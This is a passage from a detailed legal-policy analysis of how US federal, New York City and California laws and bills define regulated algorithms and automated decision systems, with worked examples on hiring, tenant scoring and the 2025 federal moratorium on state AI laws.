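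The words "derived from" can bring simple tools under the definition. Suppose a bank trains a model on old loans and prints the result as a table of points for branch staff to add up. The table is simple, but the bank derived it from machine learning, so it arguably meets the definition. The *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act* (2024), a House bill that never passed, covers processes that use machine learning or something similarly complex, and explicitly adds "a deterministic computational process derived from" such a process. Without that addition, a company could train a model, turn the results into fixed rules and argue that the rules no longer used machine learning.

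For a formula like the one Idaho used to cut Medicaid benefits, coverage would depend on how the weights were chosen. The formula might qualify if they were fitted to past budgets, but it would not if an official picked them in a meeting, even though badly guessed weights can do as much damage as a bad model.

The floor answers the complaint that these laws cover every spreadsheet, and it saves small businesses from paying for audits of arithmetic that anyone can check. It may also push companies toward simple rules that a rejected applicant can understand. But it is the wrong test if the aim is to prevent discrimination. A landlord can exclude voucher holders with a scoring sheet that deducts points for a housing voucher, and under this bill that sheet would get less scrutiny than a fairer but more complicated model. Other civil rights laws might still forbid the deduction, but the evaluation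 that could have revealed it would not happen.

### Software that creates information

The 2022 privacy bill covered software that decided, ranked or recommended. The AI Civil Rights Act also covers a process that "creates or facilitates the creation of a product or information", which describes a chatbot well.

The addition often makes no difference. A chatbot that condenses a job interview into a paragraph already "facilitates human decision making" if a manager uses the paragraph to choose whom to hire. The new wording matters when software affects someone's chances without feeding into anyone's decision. For example, a chatbot on a housing authority's website might give a tenant the wrong deadline for rent assistance, so the tenant never applies and loses the money. No official made a decision, but the chatbot provided information that affected access to housing.

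The 2025 requirement that the output be "an integral part of the consequential action" makes that case less certain. The bill doesn't define "integral". A treatment plan that a model writes for a patient is surely integral to the patient's care. A job advertisement that a model drafts might have counted in 2024 as information created for hiring, but an employer could now argue that the hiring happens later and doesn't depend on who wrote the advertisement. The tenant's case depends on what counts as the "action". The answer may be integral to the authority's process of taking applications, but it is not part of the grant of assistance.

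The new qualifier doesn't apply when an algorithm makes a decision or helps a person make one. A company can't avoid coverage by showing that a manager gave the chatbot's summary little weight, because a summary that played a small part still facilitated the decision. The 2025 change therefore narrows the bill mostly for peripheral uses like advertising, customer service and general information.

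Representative Shontel Brown introduced the Securing Elections From AI Deception Act (H.R. 8858) in June 2024, three months before Markey's bill. Her bill's definition has the same four functions but leaves out the companion term, "consequential action", so under the House text almost any AI system that produces something is a covered algorithm. This breadth is harmless in the parts of the bill on elections, which forbid using such a system to deprive people of their vote and require a disclaimer on certain AI-generated election content.

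Its fifth section, however, forbids developers and deployers to offer or use a covered algorithm "in a manner that is not safe and effective", and doesn't mention elections. Read literally, it would have let the FTC police movie recommendations and automatic captions under an election law. The section also relies on "harms identified by a pre-deployment evaluation or impact assessment", yet nothing in the bill requires either. The drafters probably copied the section from a longer text that did. This is a clear example of the problem that legislative staff described to Cavello and colleagues, in which drafters reuse a definition without the terms that used to limit it.

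### The FTC's power to change the definition

Both versions of the AI Civil Rights Act let the FTC change the meaning of "covered algorithm" by rule after public notice and comment, but the power differs between the two versions.

The 2024 text allows the FTC to "modify the definition" as it "considers appropriate". An FTC that supported the law could have widened the definition to include simple scoring tools, and one that opposed it could have tried to narrow the definition until hardly any company had duties. The 2025 text lets the FTC only add to the definition, by including "any other computational process deemed appropriate by the Commission". A later FTC could repeal such an addition but could not narrow the definition Congress wrote. Control of the agency had passed from Democratic to Republican appointees between the two bills, which may explain why their Democratic sponsors made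 the change.

When the FTC adds a process to the definition, that process need not meet the minimum complexity, perform any of the four functions or be linked to a consequential action. In theory, the agency could add a payroll program or a thermostat. This would have little effect, because the bill's main duties are themselves limited to consequential actions. The ban on discrimination concerns opportunities "related to a consequential action", and companies must evaluate an algorithm before they deploy it "for a consequential action". The FTC could more realistically use the clause to cover simple tools in areas the bill already lists, such as points sheets for scoring tenants.

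A company can't tell from the text whether that will happen, because "appropriate" doesn't specify which processes the agency might add. An employer that replaces a trained model with a ten-line formula could find a year later that the formula is covered too. The FTC can similarly add comparable areas to the list of consequential actions. The New York State Senate's text of A9654, a proposed state law, repeats the 2025 federal definition and gives a state "division" the power to add new areas.

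### Two bills named the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025

Clarke also introduced the House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, H.R. 5511, on September 19, 2025. Its central term appears to differ from the one in Wyden's S. 2164, although the release from the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) calls the two bills companions, and companion bills usually have matching texts.

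The two bills differ even in their long titles. The Senate bill requires impact assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes", while the official record of H.R. 5511 refers to "certain algorithms". Congress Docket, a website that publishes summaries of bills, lists "covered algorithm" among the House bill's 14 defined terms. Its summary describes a covered algorithm as a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques, and lists the same functions as the AI Civil Rights Act. The size thresholds match Wyden's.

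S. 2164 has 16 definitions. Removing "automated decision system", "augmented critical decision process" and "passive computing infrastructure" and adding "covered algorithm" gives 14. That fits the summary, which describes assessments of covered algorithms and doesn't mention augmented critical decision processes. If the count is a reliable guide, the change in the House bill goes beyond renaming, and the bill may require a large company to examine only the algorithm and not the process around it.

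Clarke's release doesn't explain the change and still refers to "automated decision systems". The advocacy group EPIC (2025) endorsed the two bills as if they were one. LegiScan's *US HB5511* shows the House bill still in committee. It lists S. 2164 only as "related", but marks the two AI Civil Rights Acts as the "same". Clarke leads both House bills and may have wanted them to share a vocabulary. Four of the five senators behind S. 3308 also sponsor S. 2164, so the difference doesn't seem to reflect a policy disagreement.

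### A points sheet for tenants

The choice of term can affect whether a bill covers even a simple scoring system. In a hypothetical case, a landlord gives each applicant 40 points for an income of at least three times the rent, 30 for having no eviction filing in the past five years, and 30 for having spent two years at the last address. An employee enters the answers in a spreadsheet and rejects anyone with fewer than 60 points. An applicant who meets the income requirement but has just moved, and who faced an eviction case in the past five years that the court dismissed, gets 40 points and is rejected.

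One landlord has annual receipts of $60 million and another has $2 million. Neither has a larger parent company or records on a million people. Either landlord may have chosen the points by judgment or taken them from a model trained on past tenants' payment records.

| Source of the points | Landlord's receipts | S. 2164 | H.R. 5511, as summarized | S. 3308 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | $60 million | Covered | Probably not | Probably not |
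| Judgment | $2 million | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
| Trained model | $60 million | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Trained model | $2 million | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

Under S. 2164, where the points come from doesn't matter. The large landlord would have to assess both the sheet and the 60-point cutoff. The small landlord would have no duties, though it could voluntarily send the FTC a report.

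Under S. 3308, coverage depends on how the points were derived, regardless of the landlord's size. A small landlord whose sheet derives from a trained model would have to consider whether using it could plausibly cause harm, such as an adverse effect on applicants because of their race or source of income. If not, the landlord would file that finding with the FTC. If so, the landlord would need a full evaluation, which under the 2024 version meant hiring an independent auditor. That is a lot to require of someone with a few buildings. The $60 million company that made up its points without a trained model would owe nothing unless the FTC had added such sheets by rule.

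H.R. 5511 seems to combine the limits of the other two bills, a minimum threshold for the technology and a minimum company size, and it covers only one of the four cases. It is considerably narrower than Wyden's bill, which a House cosponsor might have expected it to copy.

Real landlords usually look at credit scores as well. Suppose the large landlord keeps its invented points but adds 20 for a credit score above 650. The sheet is still simple arithmetic, but the credit score comes from a statistical model that may well be complex enough to qualify. The landlord now uses that model to help decide who gets an apartment, so S. 3308 could cover the landlord as a user of the model even though it doesn't cover the sheet.

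## The "simplified output" test, from New York City's hiring law to the federal moratorium of 2025

Congress has passed none of the bills on automated decision systems or covered algorithms, so no company has had to work out whether their definitions apply to it. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to work out whether a city law on hiring software applies to them. The law defines that software partly by the kind of output it produces. In 2025 the House of Representatives used nearly the same words in a bill that would have stopped the city from enforcing the law.

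### The 2021 law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* became law without the mayor's signature, like the task force law before it. It forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for later ones.

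The definition has four parts, and a tool must meet all of them:

- It is a "computational process" derived from any of four sources: "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence".
- It "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation".
- Employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".
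- The decisions are "employment decisions that impact natural persons", which a companion term limits to screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion.

The second part has no counterpart in Senator Wyden's bills, which require only that a result serve as a basis for a decision. The city's law also requires the result to be simplified. A program that rates applicants from 1 to 100 qualifies, but one that transcribes their interviews does not, even if a manager relies on the transcript. It is less clear whether a paragraph written by a chatbot counts as simplified.

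The law also lists tools it does not cover, including a "calculator, spreadsheet, database". As in Washington State's SB 5116, the list exempts only tools that play no part in a decision, so it does not exempt a spreadsheet that ranks applicants. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, an early analysis for employers, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti thought the law would make it hard to use "a broad swath" of hiring software.

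### How the city's rule narrowed it

"Substantially assist" could describe almost any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published draft rules in September and December 2022 and a final rule in April 2023. It said it had revised the definition in the December draft "to ensure greater focus". Under the final rule, an employer substantially assists or replaces discretion with a simplified output only by using it in one of three ways:

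1. relying "solely" on it, "with no other factors considered";
2. using it as one of several criteria, if it is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set";
3. using it "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

If an employer buys software that scores applicants with machine learning, how the employer uses the scores determines whether it needs an audit.

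| Use of the score | Audit needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects the bottom half before anyone reads a résumé | Yes | Nothing else counts at that stage |
| The score counts for 40 percent, an interview for 30 and experience for 30 | Yes | The score outweighs each other criterion |
| The score, interview and experience count for a third each | No | The score does not outweigh the others |
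| A recruiter chooses, but a score below 50 cancels the choice | Yes | The score overrules a person |
| A recruiter sees the score and gives it whatever weight seems right | Depends on the recruiter | It counts only if it mattered most or changed a conclusion |

The employer in the second row can escape the law by lowering the weight to a third, without changing the software. The software's scores might still determine who gets most of the jobs, for instance if nearly all applicants do equally well in the interview. The statute's wording belongs somewhere near the middle of the scale from "facilitates" to "controlling factor", and the department moved it close to "controlling factor".

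*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law applies to screening at any point in the hiring process. An employer that lets software discard half the applicants therefore can't avoid an audit by having a person make the final choice. But according to the guide, the law doesn't cover software that scans a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. If a recruiter uses a program to choose 50 people to contact out of 10,000, the law doesn't protect the 9,950 who weren't chosen.

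The rule also defined which technology the law covers. It treats the four sources as a single group of techniques that make a prediction or classification. A computer must also identify, at least in part, the inputs and their weights in order to improve accuracy. A points sheet that a manager invented therefore falls outside the rule, although someone might well call it "data analytics". One commenter on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) page had asked it to strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law. The department could not amend the statute, but under its definition the two phrases add little to the law's scope.

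The final rule was still broader than the draft on this point. According to a summary on Mondaq, the draft covered a model only if its developers had refined it through "cross-validation or by using training and testing data", which are standard ways of checking a model against data it was not fitted to. The department dropped this requirement, which would have exempted developers who skipped the check.

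### What employers published

To measure how many employers were following the law, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers between October 24 and November 9, 2023, for the study *Null Compliance* (2024). They acted as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

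| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

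The researchers warn against concluding that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because they had no way to know how many employers it covered. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software fell outside the definition. It might also have an audit that the students missed. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a violation from a case the law doesn't cover.

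The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that a count of audits would miss. Others seem to have misread the rule. Some posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is no defense if a tool's score still outweighs everything else. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not a covered tool.

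The audits that employers did publish were very favorable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, an employer advances 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. Federal enforcers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below that level. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a published low ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit, so employers with poor results have a reason not to publish.

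A definition that depends on how an employer weighs a score makes this silence hard to challenge. The researchers would rather define a covered tool as any system that turns information about job seekers into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it is used or which technique the developer chose. That would keep the output test and drop the tests of role and technology, so an investigator could establish coverage by looking at the product. But a firm that ranks ten applicants in a spreadsheet would also need an annual audit, unless the drafters added a minimum size.

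More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports by early November 2024. That is still few for a city with so many employers, but here too the number of employers required to publish an audit is unknown.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*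 reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

All 32 companies had already published bias audits. The 17 potential problems included the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence and where the results were posted. The state's review is therefore good evidence that the city checked audits badly, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided they didn't need an audit.

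The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It was unlikely to find any, because it mostly waited for complaints, and applicants who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved. *Null Compliance* criticized the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, however, report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

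The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could help it check their claims about how much a score counts. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, so an employer that decides for itself that it is exempt faces little risk of enforcement.

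### The same phrase in a federal bill

On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill containing much of President Trump's domestic program. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) warned businesses about the bill's provision on state AI laws. In the House-passed text published by the U.S. Congress, section 43201 would have barred every state and "political subdivision" for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its definition of automated decision systems closely follows New York City's.

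| Part of the definition | Local Law 144 (2021) | H.R. 1, as the House passed it (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A "computational process" derived from the four sources | The same, with the same four sources |
| Output | "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" | "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" |
| Role | "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | "to materially influence or replace human decision making" |
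| Decisions | Hiring and promotion | No limit |
| Exclusions | Tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people | None in the definition |

Cavello and colleagues trace the moratorium's term to the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act. The general approach does come from that bill, but the bill did not mention simplified outputs. That wording probably came from New York City's law, though the House drafters may have found it in a state text that had copied the city's.

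The moratorium would have blocked the city's law. A city is a political subdivision of its state, and requiring an annual audit clearly regulates the software. The moratorium exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, but Local Law 144 imposes only civil fines.

The two texts also treat borderline cases differently. An employer that gives a score a third of the weight in a decision needs no audit under the city's rule. But a score with that much weight surely "materially influences" the decision, so the moratorium would have stopped the city from extending its law to that employer. The department's narrow reading would not have applied to the moratorium, because it interpreted a phrase that the House drafters had replaced.

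### Why breadth cuts the other way

A bill that regulates can start with a broad definition and then narrow it. The city could begin with every computational process that produces a score, then limit the law to hiring, to screening and to certain uses of the score. If the law still covered too much, the department could narrow it further by rule. When a definition is too broad, some employers have to undergo an unnecessary audit.

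When a bill preempts state law, states can no longer regulate software that meets its definition, so widening the definition removes existing protections without replacing them. H.R. 1 also had no list of important decisions or minimum company size to narrow the definition's effect, and it gave no agency the job of refining the term. A company accused of violating a state law could have argued that its software was an automated decision system, and judges would have had to decide case by case what the term covered.

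Under H.R. 1, a car insurer would have had a serious argument that a state could not enforce a law limiting how insurers use credit scores. A credit score is a simplified output from statistical modeling, and it influences what a driver pays. The insurer could have made this argument even if the legislators who passed the law had never thought about AI.

The section also used the same definition to describe software that the Department of Commerce could buy to replace its old business systems. A broad definition was harmless there and probably useful, since it gave the department more products to choose from.

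The House drafters had a plausible reason to cover automated decision systems as well as AI. Many state bills regulate such systems, and a moratorium on AI laws alone would have encouraged states to regulate the same products under that name. But the bill's definition of an AI system already covered any tool that operates "in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence", so the extra term mattered most for older statistical software such as credit scores, where the case for a national pause was weakest.

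### The dispute over scope

Supporters mainly argued that separate state laws would burden AI companies. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer wrote that a patchwork of "conflicting and costly" rules would hurt the country in its competition with China, as IAPP reported. A spokesman for Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, said Polis supported the moratorium, although it threatened his state's AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, backed it.

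The patchwork argument is a reason to preempt laws aimed at AI developers, who sell one model in every state. It is a weaker reason to preempt laws on credit scores or rents, because insurers and landlords have always worked under different rules in different states.

Critics quoted by PYMNTS warned that the definition would stop states from regulating many technologies "beyond AI". Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate monopolies, said automated decision systems "are used in every facet of our economy and society". He named RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the insurer UnitedHealth among the companies that would escape accountability. Goodwin also expected effects on oversight of finance, insurance, education and health care.

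Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) pointed out that the definition could defeat state child-safety laws that many Republicans favored. The argument is strongest for laws on social media feeds, because a feed's recommendations influence what a child decides to watch. A company would still have had to persuade a court that choosing the next video is the kind of "human decision making" the drafters meant.

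S.T.O.P.'s *Automated Decision System Regulation Survey 2023* (2023) records that opponents of regulation in state legislatures had often objected that "automated decision systems" could include ordinary spreadsheets. In the moratorium debate, the term's breadth helped the side that wanted less regulation, and advocates of state laws objected to it, though both groups had read the wording correctly.

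Supporters could have answered the opponents by pointing to an exception that mentioned any "generally applicable law" that treats AI and comparable software alike. A state might have relied on it to keep enforcing its ordinary discrimination or consumer protection laws. But the drafters joined the exception's conditions with "and". Read literally, a law also had to have the "primary purpose and effect" of removing obstacles to AI or speeding its adoption, and no discrimination law has that purpose. A state could still have argued, sensibly, that a general law does not regulate AI at all. But that reading would have made the exception for general laws mostly pointless, and courts usually try to avoid such results.

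### The Senate vote

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that the Senate's version tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding. Opponents by then included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected partly because the language would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to pass the moratorium, agreed to cut it from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws.

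Blackburn backed out of the deal during the all-night voting session. She joined Senators Maria Cantwell, Susan Collins and Edward Markey (the sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act) in proposing an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The rest of the bill became law three days later, according to the official summary of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025).

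The margin doesn't mean that 99 senators rejected the definition. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans wanted to keep their own states' AI laws and others disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Still, the attempted compromise suggests that the definition's scope mattered. It was meant to save the moratorium by exempting particular kinds of state law, and those exemptions would have been less necessary if the definition had covered fewer laws. Members of Congress have since proposed other ways to preempt state AI laws.

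## California's bills and rules on automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 California enacted AB 302, which required the state's Department of Technology to list the "high-risk" automated decision systems (ADS) that state agencies used or planned to use. Its definition of ADS includes the phrase "simplified output", as does New York City's law, so the House drafters of the 2025 moratorium could have found the phrase in either. Legislators later reused AB 302's definition in bills that put duties on employers and software companies.

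### The state's inventory

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reproduces the inventory definition, which describes the technology and its "simplified output" in nearly the same words as New York City's law. California dropped "substantially" from the city's phrase "substantially assist or replace" and instead required that the system "materially impacts natural persons". A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", such as those on housing, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice.

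The definition is broad, as Richardson recommended for inventories, but the Department of Technology let each agency judge whether its own systems qualified. In May 2025, the technology reporter Khari Johnson revealed that none of the nearly 200 state bodies that answered had reported a high-risk system. Johnson pointed out that the prison system scored people on their risk of committing new crimes. The state's unemployment office had also used software to flag suspicious claims. Around the end of 2020, the office stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims, more than 600,000 of which proved legitimate.

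The prisons department took the same position a few months later, when the Legislature asked agencies what a new ADS bill, AB 1018, would cost them. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), the department said it used no platforms "it considers to be" automated decision systems, but then named several risk assessment tools that the bill might cover. These included COMPAS, a commercial program it uses to assess prisoners' needs, and the Static-99R, which it applies to every eligible sex offender before release on parole. The department could argue that COMPAS only helps staff plan services. That argument is harder to make for the Static-99R, because a parole risk score is a simplified output from a statistical model in an area that the inventory law names.

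Other agencies read nearly the same definition very differently. The State Water Board feared it covered Excel workbooks and predicted costs of millions of dollars a year. The State Controller said every state body would be a deployer. The Department of Finance thought the bill might apply to its trial of generative AI for analyzing legislation. Agencies had reasons to report nothing in the inventory and to exaggerate the cost of a bill they would have to obey, so neither set of answers is a reliable count. A central office that checked the tools itself would have produced a better count.

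Legislators have also tried, without success, to regulate state agencies' systems directly. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 892, a bill on buying such systems. In May 2026, a Senate committee held back SB 1248, another bill on state agencies' systems (LegiScan, *CA SB1248*, 2026).

### One author, three bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, has tried three times to regulate automated decisions by businesses and government agencies. Her first bill, AB 331 of 2023, died in an Assembly committee. AB 2930 of 2024 died without a vote on the Senate floor. She introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. The bills' wording changed both within each session and between sessions.

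| Text | Regulated term | Required role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (2023) | "automated decision tool" | To "make, or be a controlling factor in making" it |
| AB 2930, spring 2024 | "automated decision tool" | The same |
| AB 2930, as later amended | "automated decision tool" | To make it or be a "substantial factor" in making it |
| AB 1018, April 2025 | "covered ADS" | To "make or facilitate" it |
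| AB 1018, August 2026 | "covered ADS", limited to systems that profile people | To "make or facilitate" it |

Bauer-Kahan moved from the highest threshold for coverage in AB 331 to the lowest in AB 1018, on the scale that Rice and colleagues describe. A hiring score that was one factor among several could therefore have fallen outside AB 331, but AB 1018 would have covered it.

The definition of the covered technology also changed. AB 331 applied only to tools that used AI, which it defined much as the federal statute of 2020 does, by "human-defined objectives". AB 1018 used the inventory law's definition, which also includes statistical modeling and data analytics. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that AB 1018 and two other bills of 2025 had "harmonized definitions" based on that law, so an employer subject to several of these bills would have had only one definition of an ADS to learn.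 But AB 1018 also adopted the simplified output test, which AB 331 did not have, and this left room to dispute whether the bill covered software that produces paragraphs instead of scores.

### When a model's developer had no such use in mind

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 331*, shows that the first bill defined tools by their purpose. It covered a tool only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or "specifically modified" it, to make or control consequential decisions. According to DLA Piper's summary, the definition of a developer also depended on "intended purpose".

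If an employer had asked an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, neither the chatbot's developer nor the employer would have had duties under AB 331. The developer had not built the model for hiring, and the employer was using an unmodified chatbot, which was not an automated decision tool. A software vendor that adapted the same model into a hiring product would have been a developer. The committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a bill that covered the same tools and used the same "controlling factor" test. The bill's developer definition appears to have still depended on what a system was built or adapted to do.

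AB 1018 at first removed this limit. The committee's April 2025 analysis, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, defines a covered ADS as one "designed or used" to make or facilitate a consequential decision. The employer's chatbot would therefore have qualified once the employer used it to rank people. The chatbot's maker would arguably have been a developer, because that term covered anyone who "designs, codes, substantially modifies, or otherwise produces" a system that facilitates such decisions.

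The developer's main duty was to evaluate each "developer-approved use", meaning a setting in which it "intends" the system to make or facilitate these decisions. A developer that approved no such uses would have had little to evaluate. The bill instead gave a developer's responsibilities to a deployer if its decisions affected roughly 6,000 people in three years and it had not received the developer's documentation. An employer that ranked 10,000 applicants with a chatbot, but not one that ranked 500, might have had to evaluate the system itself.

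This was a sensible way to allocate responsibility, because the employer knows what question it is asking the model. The employer can also test for some kinds of bias without seeing inside the model, for instance by changing the names on résumés and comparing the rankings. But it can do much less about a problem it finds, and the model's maker might release a new version a month later.

Amendments of September 5, 2025 largely excluded generative AI from the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses described them as "carving out generative AI systems". A week later Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said the pause would allow talks with the governor's office. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, counted more than 70 opponents of the bill.

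### AB 1018's last text

The bill came back in August 2026 with fewer duties. OCBC, a business group that opposed the bill, reports in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that amendments had removed the impact assessments and outside audits. The amended bill mainly required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information. Deployers still had to tell people that they used a covered ADS, but most duties to explain or reconsider a decision applied only after an "adverse outcome".

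GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, a bill-tracking page, gives the bill's August 28 text. An adverse outcome there includes a refusal, but it includes a worse price or terms only if these are likely to limit or effectively deny a person's access, or otherwise "fundamentally alter" it. A lender that charged one borrower a slightly higher interest rate than similar borrowers would probably have owed no explanation. The list of covered areas had shrunk from 14 to seven, losing criminal justice, utilities, legal services and elections, among others.

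The most important change for general-purpose models was to exclude from covered ADS any generative AI system "not intended or advertised to be used by a deployer to profile" someone for a consequential decision. The wording leaves unclear whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the exclusion exempts both the maker of an ordinary chatbot and an employer that uses it to rank applicants, so a rejected applicant gets no notice or appeal. If it is the employer's, the exclusion has almost no effect, because an employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot intends to use it that way.

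The intention is more naturally read as the developer's, since sellers are the ones who advertise. The drafters had an understandable reason to exempt a company that never offered its model for hiring, but they exempted the system rather than the developer, and so also exempted an employer who chose to use it for hiring.

Two other definitions were circular. A covered ADS was one that a deployer used "to profile a natural person", and to profile meant "to use a covered ADS" that takes in personal information and issues a simplified output about the person. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant, and replacing "covered ADS" with "automated decision system" in the definition of "profile" would have fixed the problem. Pham and colleagues found a similar circularity in the AI Civil Rights Act.

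The drafters also responded to the complaint about spreadsheets by excluding them outright, without New York City's condition that the spreadsheet play no part in a decision. Read literally, the text would have let a landlord avoid the law by copying a trained model's weights into Excel. But a judge could have held that the exclusion covered only spreadsheets that store data, not those that score people, because the list of exclusions ended with "or other compilation of data or information".

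According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1018* page, a hiring exception let deployers skip the notice required after an adverse outcome when software sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications". The bill did not define that phrase. The drafters probably meant ordinary requirements such as a nursing license, but in discrimination law the phrase refers to a narrow defense for employers who openly exclude a protected group.

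OCBC acknowledged that the bill was more targeted but still opposed it as another layer of state-specific rules. On August 30, with one day left in the session, the Senate moved AB 1018 to its final stage before a floor vote. The California Hospital Association, which also opposed the bill, reports in its *Bill Tracker* that it died when it missed the deadline to pass. Because the two-year session has ended, Bauer-Kahan would have to introduce a fourth bill to try again.

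### The privacy agency's rule, draft by draft

California's general rule on automated decisions by businesses came from the California Privacy Protection Agency. State privacy law directed the agency to give people rights over "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT), including rights to access information and opt out, but left the agency to define the term. The agency's drafts moved in the opposite direction from Bauer-Kahan's bills.

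| Draft | What the technology does | A score that a manager considers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking" | Counts if it helps at all |
| March 2024, kept in the formal proposal of November 2024 | Executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially" facilitates human decision-making | Counts if it is a "key factor" |
| May 2025, kept in the final rule | Replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | Counts only if the manager's review falls short of the rule's test |

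Like Senator Wyden's 2022 bill, the first draft of the ADMT rule covered any "system, software, or process" that "uses computation". It also kept the word "facilitate" from his 2019 bill. Its phrase "make or execute a decision" appeared again in H.R. 9125 in 2026. Unlike those federal bills, every draft of the rule applied only to technology that processes personal information.

Under the final rule, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide "without human involvement". For a person to count as involved, that person must:

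1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The business has to meet all three conditions to stay outside the rule. A clerk who understands a tenant score but must reject everyone below 600 doesn't meet the third. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings an hour has the authority to change them but doesn't meet the second. The test therefore requires more than putting a person at the end of the process, but it still exempts some decisions that depend heavily on software. A loan officer who studies each file and then follows the model 99 times in 100 may meet all three conditions, and the lender would then have no ADMT duties for those loans.

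The rule also excludes web hosting, data storage, firewalls, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they do not replace human decision-making. For example, the rule still covers a spreadsheet formula that rejects tenants by itself. The main duties apply to "significant decisions" about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Because the rule is part of the state's consumer privacy law, it does not apply to government agencies, so it could not have applied to the prison or unemployment systems that the inventory missed.

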